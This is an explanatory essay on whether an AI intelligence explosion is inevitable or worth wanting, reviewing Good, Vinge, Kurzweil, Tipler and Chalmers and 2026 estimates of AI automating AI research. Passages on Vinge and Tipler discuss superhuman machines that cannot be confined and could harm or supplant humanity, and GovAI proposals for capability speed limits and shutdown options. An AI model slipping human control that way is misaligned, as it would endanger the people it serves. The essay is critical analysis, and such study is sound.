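# Whether a technological singularity is worth wanting, and whether its inevitability could justify pursuing it

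## What an intelligence explosion is, and what "inevitable" can mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. The statistician I. J. Good named this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. It would produce superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the subject disagree about whether an intelligence explosion can happen, how soon it might, and whether people should want it.

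Some of them add that the singularity will come whatever anyone does, and a few conclude that people may as well pursue it. Others hold that it will come only if people choose to build the machines, in which case anyone who proposes building them should justify doing so to the rest of us. The dispute is hard to follow unless we are clear about what would happen and especially about the word "inevitable", which covers at least three different claims.

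### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people built the first one, it could presumably design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

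Irving John Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make. People often quote only this part, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. *The coming technological singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes a longer version, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

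The argument has two weak points. The first is the assumption that a machine that could design a better machine would do so. It would still need an instruction or a motive, along with chips, electricity and time. In an earlier version, Good (1962) had people supply the instruction. They would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The 1965 wording omits this request. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with an explicit exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones.

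The bare argument's other weakness is that it doesn't specify how large the improvements are or how quickly they come. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows why speed matters more than size if "singularity" has its literal mathematical meaning of growth without limit in a finite time. Suppose each generation of machines takes a year to design the next. After ten years there have been ten generations, and capability is finite however large each step was. Now suppose the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, and the next a quarter. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and capability grows without limit even if every step is the same size. Physical limits would cut such a series short, but machines do not need infinite ability to leave people far behind. A handful of large steps might be enough, so Good's conclusion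 could hold for practical purposes even without a literal singularity.

### Three uses of "singularity"

People also use "singularity" for things other than an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three uses of the word in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil use "singularity" to mean accelerating change. In their view, technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. The strong version holds that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which let forecasters date the arrival of artificial intelligence. For Vinge, the singularity is a horizon beyond which the future is different in kind, because technology has improved on human intelligence. In the strong version, that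 future is wholly unpredictable, because predicting what the new minds will do would require being as clever as they are. The intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky credits to Good and himself, is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. In its strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

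The MIRI post argues that the core claims are compatible, but that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending today's curve for computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This contradicts both the horizon claim, that the world after that point cannot be predicted, and the explosion claim, that progress would by then no longer follow the old curve.

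Evidence that a singularity is inevitable in one sense of the word does not carry over to the others. Decades of steady improvement in chips support the idea of accelerating change, but they don't show whether machines will ever design their own successors. If the singularity is a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything about life, enthusiasts cannot promise that life beyond it will be good. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, unless an author uses it otherwise.

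### How near an explosion is

An intelligence explosion would require AI research itself to become automatic, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of that work AI does. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released its figures on 17 September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is level 4, where the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and at level 3 AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. None of the areas that Anthropic measured has reached level 5, where, according to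 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

These are a company's figures about itself, compiled from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries risks. A larger problem here is that the share of work Claude leads does not measure how fast research progresses. If all the research had to be done in sequence and the 26% took no time, the remaining 74% would still limit the overall speedup to about 1.35 times. Claude's help with that remainder would raise the figure, but we cannot tell from the index by how much.

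Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to address the rate directly. ("Recursive self-improvement" is the current name for AI that improves AI, though people disagree about how much improvement the term requires.) They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reject it, because machines could take over all AI research without producing an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop runs short of data, computing power or human judgement. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though nobody adds researchers or computing power from outside.

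Their model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop, after an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, gives a single number. Below one, progress slows unless people keep adding inputs. At exactly one it is exponential, and above one it accelerates by itself. With the estimates available to them the condition comes to

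1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1

The 1 is the return to research, which they get because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They measure capability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a composite score across many tests. The unknown, *r*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on that index, and it has to exceed 0.15.

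They estimated *r* roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent. The sixteenth root of four is about 1.09, so productivity rose about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, so the loop does not yet sustain itself. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value of *r* even lower.

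The estimate is an average over all 16 points, though, and they expect the return to be rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return over those points would be about 19%, well above the line. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same authors for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. So the 9% is some evidence about the recent return but a rather weak guide to next year's.

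A paper of 28 September 2026 looks further ahead. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, together with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, notes that only some thousands of people work on the most advanced systems, whereas AI systems can run in many copies at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that years of progress could be compressed into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation. They do not regard this as settled. According to an Axios account relayed on 5 October by the Greek site InfoCom in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026),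 they say that hardware limits, the difficulty of complete automation and falling returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion.

The two September papers are compatible. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate how strong the loop has been while people still do much of the work, and the Hinton group asks what happens once people no longer do. Cunningham and his co-authors also cite Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would complete the automation, but whether an explosion followed would still depend on the elasticities.

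### Three kinds of inevitability

These figures don't show whether people could stop the process if they wanted to. Whether it is inevitable depends on that, but people who discuss inevitability conflate claims that call for different responses.

An event is unconditionally inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone chooses. The evening tide, for example, will reach the harbour however the town council votes. Trying to prevent such an event is a waste of effort, and the sensible response is to prepare for it, in this case by moving the boats.

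An event is conditionally inevitable if it will happen unless some named condition holds, such as a joint decision to stop. For example, a bath with the tap running will overflow unless somebody turns it off. Warning the household about this gives them a reason to turn off the tap, not a reason to leave it running. This leaves open how hard it would be to stop and what people would give up by stopping.

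An event is inevitable for an agent if that one person, company or state cannot prevent it, though many acting together might. A driver who stays at home on a holiday weekend will not prevent the traffic jam, but if a fifth of the drivers stayed at home there might not be one. The driver can conclude that staying at home is useless as a way of preventing jams, but not that jams are beyond anyone's control or that he should drive. If he dislikes jams, he still has a reason to support a toll or staggered holidays.

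This last claim does not imply the first, because a group can often do what no member can. Every company and every government can truthfully say that it could not halt AI development alone, and together these statements make it easy to conclude that nobody can halt it.

Unlike the tide, an intelligence explosion depends on what people choose to do, because Good's first machine needs researchers, chip factories and a great deal of electricity. Anyone who calls the explosion unconditionally inevitable is therefore predicting that people will supply these in every realistic scenario, and evidence about human choices bears on that prediction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and they think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible.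 The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, writes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that the likelihood depends partly on whether companies decide to automate their research. Even the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that is quickly automating its research, has written that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", in a passage Pouladian quotes in *The bottleneck migrates*.

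The proposals in the GovAI summary also assume that governments could slow an intelligence explosion. The summary recommends that they set a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, build the option of shutting down dangerous experiments, and prepare international agreements that would let states slow down without fear of falling behind. That fear is what one would expect if the explosion were inevitable for each agent separately.

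This does not establish that a halt is feasible. Developers may build a cancelled data centre elsewhere, and a treaty that has only been recommended restrains nobody. The condition for preventing an event can also be so unlikely to hold that a planner does well to treat the event as certain. But the planner is then relying on an estimate of what people will agree to, which can change, perhaps partly through the planner's own actions.

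### A prediction is not a reason

Even if the explosion were certain, it would not follow that anyone should bring it about. Similarly, if a doctor expects a patient to die within the year, that is not a reason for the family to hasten the death.

Good made both kinds of claim. His argument about machines designing machines is a conditional prediction: if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an explosion follows. He also forecast, in a sentence that *The coming technological singularity* reproduces, that somebody would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Good opened his own paper with a third claim, that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Only this third claim, if true, is a reason to build one, and the outcome of the forecast is not evidence for or against it.

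Predictions matter to decisions because they change which options remain open. The boat owner always wanted a dry boat, and he learns from the tide table that he must move it to keep it dry. In the same way, someone convinced that an explosion is coming may have reason to influence when it happens, who controls it, or how safe the first systems are. Each of these reasons depends on a premise about value, such as that sooner is better than later, or that one company would handle the machines better than another. That premise needs its own defence, which the prediction cannot provide. If the explosion is unconditionally inevitable, nobody's effort can affect whether it happens, so the justification for acting must come entirely from the premise about value.

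### Good for whom

Two people can accept the same facts about an intelligence explosion and still disagree over whether to want it, because they may be considering different kinds of value. Agent-relative value is how good an outcome is for a particular person or group and those they care about, while agent-neutral value is how good it is from no particular point of view. When a parent wins the last place at a good school for her daughter, the outcome has agent-relative value for the family but may have no agent-neutral value, since another child has lost the place. Likewise, a person with an incurable illness might have strong agent-relative reasons to want superintelligence soon, in the hope of a cure, without being able to show that hurrying would be better for the world.

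People also disagree about who counts. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist whichever option people choose. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child have made nothing worse for the child, because there is no such child. The view counts the deaths of everyone alive at the time of human extinction but gives no weight to the generations who would have followed. People who reject it often think those generations would be most of the loss.

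Someone can hold the person-affecting view without being selfish. She can be strictly agent-neutral, giving a stranger's life the same weight as her own, as long as the stranger exists or will exist anyway. She might still accept a gamble with human survival on behalf of everyone now living, while someone who also counts possible future people would refuse it, even if they agree on every probability.

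## Vinge, Kurzweil and Tipler on why it cannot be stopped

Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler each argued that nobody can stop an intelligence explosion. Vinge reasoned from competition between people, Kurzweil from the history of technology, and Tipler from the fate of the universe. If any of them is right, disagreements about whose interests count can affect how people prepare for it but not whether it comes. Kurzweil and Tipler welcomed the prospect, while Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result.

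### Vinge's argument from competition

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the claim of inevitability to an article that Vinge published in 1983. He wrote there that nobody could yet predict which technical process would bring the singularity about, and that this was not important. Ten years later, in *The coming technological singularity*, he added a reason that concerns how people behave. It runs roughly as follows:

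1. Every advance in automation gives those who have it a compelling advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
2. If some people forbid themselves an advance of this kind, others will therefore make it first.
3. If machines can be more intelligent than people at all, a series of such advances will eventually produce them.
4. So if the singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge thought this would hold even if every government in the world understood the threat and lived in "deadly fear" of it.

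The "if" in Vinge's conclusion concerns only technology. He mentioned a conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the computers of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Chips would then stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate their design, and the singularity might never come. He did not expect this, and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he claimed that if the singularity was technically possible, it was inevitable whatever people chose.

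Vinge's premises support only a weaker claim, inevitability for an agent. A law in one country leaves other countries free to go ahead, so no country can prevent the singularity by itself. If all governments passed and enforced such a law, the "someone else" who gets there first would have to be a government that cheats or a private group that evades all of them. Vinge gave no argument that such a group would always exist and always succeed. A project that needs chip factories and a great deal of electricity is hard to hide, although better algorithms could make hiding it easier over time.

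Vinge's argument is stronger on what a law would have to forbid. Superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks, or from people working ever more closely with machines, and he thought most people developing such tools did not recognise where their work was leading. A ban on building "thinking machines" would not apply to an engineer who improves the software that a research team uses to share its results. So a ban on AI alone might only delay the singularity. Vinge's argument does not rule out such a delay, which would still matter to the people who live through it.

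Competition also explains the last step less well than the earlier ones. Vinge held that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, and that it would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the first country to build one would gain no military advantage, because it could not control the machine. A government that understood this would have little reason to race, even if it expected a rival to. Vinge could answer that nobody will recognise the last step in time, and he did expect the event to surprise even the researchers involved. But then people would be going ahead because they did not know where the danger begins, and better ways of measuring what machines can do would weaken the argument.

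Vinge wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can set off and perhaps direct, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear. He did not conclude that people should bring the singularity about. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but by the end of the essay he was no longer confident, partly because a reviewer had pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

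### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument does not depend on rivalry. He uses "singularity" for a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, a definition that *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes. As Fisher and Severini report, he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge at that point, and he puts it in the mid-2040s. He has defended the prediction in books published in 1990, 2005 and 2024. The argument is:

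1. Each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then rapidly, and then levels off as it nears its limits.
2. When one technology levels off another takes over, and its curve is steeper because it builds on those before it.
3. The S-curves therefore add up to exponential growth in technology as a whole.
4. This growth has gone on throughout history and will continue.
5. So machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and merge with it.

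The best evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil told Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was only the fifth technology to deliver exponential growth. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he said that the power and price-performance of information technology roughly double every year. He also extrapolates far beyond computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the first decade is worth 20 years at the rate of the year 2000, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. The total is 20,460 years, which is close to his figure.

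The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit the curve. Kurzweil replied, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that adding more points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether anyone could name a calculating device of 1901 with better price-performance than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can check calculations per dollar, but the law is meant to cover much more. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil extends it back to the Big Bang and plots the origin of life, of brains capable of abstract thought and of human technology on one curve. Someone has to choose which events to plot, and people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, which by itself would make history seem to speed up.

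A series of S-curves, with each new technology replacing the last, also need not produce exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If the technologies' performance ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, performance rises tenfold each decade, which is exponential growth. If the ceilings are 10, 20 and 30, growth is only linear. And if each ceiling is ten times the last, but each technology takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, growth is slower than any exponential. Computing has followed the first pattern for about a century, which is a reason to expect some more of it but doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time or have a high enough ceiling.

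Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early work on complexity supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks that the total must level off too. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that every exponential curve that describes real growth is the early part of an S-curve. A quantity *y* that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage each year:

d*y*/d*t* = *ky*

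On the standard S-curve, called logistic, the percentage shrinks as *y* approaches a ceiling *L*:

d*y*/d*t* = *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*)

When *y* is 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and nobody with ordinary data could tell the two curves apart. When it reaches 13%, an exponential that started out alongside it is about 15% higher. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis treats 13% as the latest point at which the "knee" can come, where growth begins to look explosive. Growth from there to the ceiling is less than eightfold, so he allows Kurzweil only about one more order of magnitude. He adds that US economic output has already stopped growing exponentially.

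That estimate depends on where the knee is, and a true exponential has none. It looks the same at every scale, so where it seems to turn upwards depends on the choice of axes. Modis therefore has to estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to data, which is difficult while growth is still fast. Fisher and Severini give the example of a 2005 forecast in which Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72%. Use in the United States has since reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had offered the figure as notional. Still, the internet was an easy case because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, and nobody knows of a similar limit on technology as a whole.

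Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast, but it concedes that growth will level off eventually. In that case, the singularity comes only if the ceiling is high enough, which is an empirical question that a law of endless acceleration cannot settle. Modis's objection leaves the same question open, because machines could far surpass people before levelling off.

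Similar extrapolations have been wrong before. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams inferred a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He came to expect technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### What falling research productivity implies

Fisher and Severini also cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The decline appears in chips, agriculture and cancer research. Fisher and Severini read it as evidence against accelerating returns, because research productivity should rise if Kurzweil's law holds.

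The finding is consistent with exponential progress in chips. Progress is the product of research productivity and research effort, so if productivity halves every 13 years, effort must double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to maintain the pace. On this account, chips improved steadily because companies and governments kept hiring more researchers, even as the returns to each researcher fell.

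Kurzweil treats the growth as a property of technology itself. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* quotes him saying in 2020, when asked about ethical debates, that they are "like stones in a stream" and the water runs around them. On this view, the singularity would be inevitable whatever people chose. But if the curve depends on ever more people doing research, it continues only while someone pays them. Societies nearly always chose to pay in the period the historical record covers, so we cannot tell from it what would happen if they chose otherwise. The record supports at most the claim that the growth will continue unless people stop supplying the effort or the problems become too hard for the effort they supply.

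Kurzweil could answer that AI will soon supply the research effort. Millions of artificial researchers might more than make up for the falling returns. Whether they would depends on the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues modelled, which by their loose estimate does not yet sustain itself. This answer therefore relies on a claim about that loop rather than on a law of history, and people would first have to build and power the loop.

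### Tipler's argument from physics

Tipler made the most ambitious claim of the three. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, claimed to show that the known laws of physics imply a singularity. He was contributing to a journal symposium on David Chalmers's work, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his reply to the contributors, summarises the argument in these steps:

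1. If the universe expanded for ever, black holes would evaporate. This would violate unitarity, a basic principle of quantum mechanics on which physical processes do not destroy information. So the universe must end in collapse.
2. The collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics unless the universe has no event horizons, which are boundaries from beyond which no signal can arrive. Removing them takes a spatially closed universe and an infinite series of "Kasner crushings", in which the collapsing universe contracts unevenly in different directions.
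3. No unintelligent process could produce this series.
4. No carbon-based life could survive so close to the collapse.
5. So artificial intelligence must exist, and physics requires a singularity.

If this worked, it would establish unconditional inevitability in the strictest sense, since nobody can vote to change quantum mechanics.

Chalmers wrote that he lacked the expertise to judge the physics, but he expected most physicists to question several of the claims, including that black hole evaporation violates unitarity and that the universe must collapse. A philosophical critique published by Internet Infidels is harsher about the Omega Point theory, the larger cosmology behind the argument. It finds no reason to think the theory true and some grounds for thinking it incoherent.

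Chalmers also objected to the last steps, on grounds that do not depend on physics. Even if carbon-based life could not survive near the collapse, some natural form of life with a different chemistry might, and it could produce the crushings as well as an AI could. Tipler also did not show that the intelligence must exceed ours, so an AI at or below the human level might be able to produce them. The premises therefore require at most intelligence that is not carbon-based. Chalmers said that this would still be a remarkable result, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

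The conclusion also doesn't establish when or where such machines will be built. If physics requires intelligence at the end of the universe, a civilisation in another galaxy could provide it billions of years from now. Humans could refuse for ever to build the machines without breaking any of the laws that Tipler cites. When he does give a date, he relies on an ordinary forecast. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) expected desktop computers to match the supercomputers of 2015 within twenty years, and expected hackers to then solve the problem of programming AI. That prediction may be right, but it needs the same kind of evidence as Kurzweil's.

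### From the ethics of science to a good outcome

Tipler is unusual in arguing that the singularity must also be good. The first reason in his abstract is that science and rationality have a built-in ethical system, which will keep AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". The second is that life of any sort can survive only if the singularity occurs.

The ethical system comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the honesty that science demands. Tipler treats these demands as moral imperatives that bind every rational being, and he reasons that destroying other rational beings would make such honesty impossible. Researchers who fake their data will not learn much, but this shows only that anyone who wants to discover the truth has a reason to search for it honestly. A burglar studying a lock has the same reason to be honest with himself about how it works, and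 he can still use what he learns to break into the house.

Even a duty that binds every scientist would not physically prevent anything, because scientists, like other people, sometimes do what they ought not to do. To conclude that AIs could not destroy humanity, Tipler needs a fact about how they work, such as that violent machines would be bad at science. He suggested something like this in 2015. Science depends on free and non-violent exchange between researchers, he wrote, so AIs will be "born" with a non-violent attitude, since without it they could not adapt to space. But researchers can be peaceful with each other and dangerous to outsiders. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos exchanged ideas with each other, and their work killed people in Hiroshima. Machines might likewise cooperate perfectly with each other and still harm humans.

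Tipler's argument from survival has a different gap. The Sun will eventually engulf the Earth, and Tipler believes that humans cannot live permanently anywhere else, so only AIs and people who have become software can carry life into space. If he is right, anyone who values the survival of life has a reason to want such beings to exist before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. But that is so far off that the reason to want them this century is weak, and a few hundred years of caution would do little harm by this standard. Survival is also not enough to make an outcome good. A universe full of thriving machines might have agent-neutral value and still be a disaster for everyone now alive. If the machines were miserable, it might be worse than an empty universe.

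Tipler dismissed the distinction between facts and values as nonsense, so he might say that physics itself settles what is good. But his case for goodness assumes that the survival of life is good, a value judgement that most people would accept but that does not come from quantum mechanics. Others reason in the opposite direction, from what would be good to what will happen. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* professes belief in a coming singularity because the alternative is "too awful to accept", given how fast weapons of mass destruction are spreading. This may be a reason to hope for a singularity, but the awfulness of the alternative has no bearing on whether one will come.

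### A philosophy of history, and a race

The political scientists Fisher and Severini call people who think AI will inevitably transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, among whom they count Vinge and Kurzweil, are certain of it. They also include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists think the transformation is only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, thought it depended on technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold.

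Fisher and Severini think the certainty comes from a philosophy of history. A strong transformationalist must be sure that intelligence can exist outside biology, that the historical process stays much the same over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Confidence in each claim separately is not enough, because someone who gave each a 90% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all three together only about a 73% chance. Fisher and Severini think that Kurzweil reaches certainty by appealing to purpose, calling the singularity our "destiny", and that others reach it by treating technology as a single force with a course of its own. The second view is technological determinism, on which human choices hardly alter how technology develops.

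Fisher and Severini suspect that the cautious version borrows from the confident one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But around 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, and Fisher and Severini think many of them may already have absorbed singularitarian ideas. This is a fair criticism of the surveys, though the idea that respondents took their forecasts from Kurzweil or Vinge is a guess.

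Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the underlying questions have no scientific answers. Economists can measure whether AI systems speed up AI research, and by how much, though only badly for now. It may well be impossible to answer whether technology as a whole will grow exponentially for the rest of history. Their objection is a serious problem for anyone who claims certainty, but much less of one for someone who uses current data to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next decade.

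Fisher and Severini's most important point is that if AGI (AI that matches human ability across many tasks) does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A company or government that thinks AGI is coming regardless will want to have it first, and its rivals will notice and speed up. So as more people accept Vinge's premise that someone else will always go ahead, it becomes more likely to be true.

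Bank runs work in a similar way. A sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail, which gives each of them good reason to withdraw money before the others do. The expectation turns out to be correct even though nothing was wrong with the bank. Governments largely stopped such runs by insuring deposits, which removed the reason to withdraw first. An AI race might be harder to stop, since no one can insure a country against losing it. But if developers' expectations about each other help drive the race, a credible assurance that rivals will slow down could change the outcome, which would then not be unconditionally inevitable.

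### Singularitarians and their trilemma

In the movement that grew up around Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas, a Singularitarian is usually defined as someone who believes that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon, and that people should act deliberately to ensure that it benefits humanity or at least does no harm. The second belief makes sense only if people can still affect the outcome. Vinge's comparison to an avalanche allows for this, because a push in the right place may change where the snow goes. If Tipler's proof succeeded, deliberate action would be unnecessary, because the machines would come and be harmless anyway.

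One objection to singularitarianism is that its central concept has no acceptable meaning. The objection is a trilemma in which "singularity" is literal, metaphorical or meaningless.

A literal, mathematical singularity would probably never occur in nature. When physicists' equations give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, they usually conclude that the theory has broken down there. Used metaphorically, "technological singularity" means a very rapid transformation of human life. The usual evidence for one is a set of exponential trends, but as Modis argued, the same data fit an S-curve, so they do not favour the singularitarian's prediction over its rival. If the term has no meaning, neither the prediction nor the duty to pursue it has any content, and people should stop using the concept and work on real problems.

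In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil rejects the literal reading of "singularity". He explains that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are large but not infinite and an outsider finds it hard to see further in. That leaves him with the metaphorical sense, where the objection is strong against anyone whose only evidence is the shape of a curve, but much weaker against Good's argument, which does not extrapolate a trend. An intelligence explosion can also be defined reasonably clearly without the word "singularity", so giving up the word would not refute the prediction.

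The objection weakens the claim about deliberate action even less. People take precautions against house fires they consider unlikely, and the duty to prepare for an intelligence explosion likewise doesn't require it to be probable, let alone inevitable. Chalmers wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would make it a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now. He conceded that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of thinking.

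## Chalmers's argument, which leaves room for refusal

David Chalmers thinks there is a good case that machines will one day far surpass people, unless people or the machines decide against it. In 2010 he restated Good's reasoning as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. Every step includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which makes his conclusion much weaker than Vinge's claim that the singularity will come whatever people choose.

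### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. With the qualification understood at every step, the argument is:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
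3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades too.
4. So AI++ will also arrive within centuries, loosely speaking.

Chalmers chose these long periods because earlier forecasts of a few decades seemed too confident to him. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. A prediction about centuries can still come true if a research programme or two fails, and such a long period also gives people time to change their minds.

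He supports the first premise mainly with an argument from emulation, which holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how easily it evolves lives where it did, so our existence is poor evidence that producing it is easy. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

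The second premise depends on whether people reach AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms seem extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but so far nobody knows how to extend it to produce something much cleverer. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent, though emulation might help people find another method.

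The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that improvement would come so easily. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expects superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but not a runaway intelligence explosion. He distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. He observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that people, not the resulting systems, were still the ones improving deep learning. That observation is now out of date, since Anthropic rates Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research. But the distinction is still useful, because a system can do a large share of today's research without making the next advance any easier to find.

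### The proportionality thesis

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one that built it, capability grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations, so a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If each generation doubled the last one's capability, it would take seven.

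If the thesis fails, the series can continue forever without raising capability much. Chalmers considers gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Even infinitely many such gains, compounded, raise capability by only about 21%. Walsh gives a similar example in which capability never more than doubles, which is right if the first gain is half the starting level. A series like this would not reach superintelligence even if nobody refused to continue it.

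To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed only slightly on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had a rare education and able colleagues. And even if a small difference in ability produces a large difference in results at one point on the scale, that might not continue for 49 generations.

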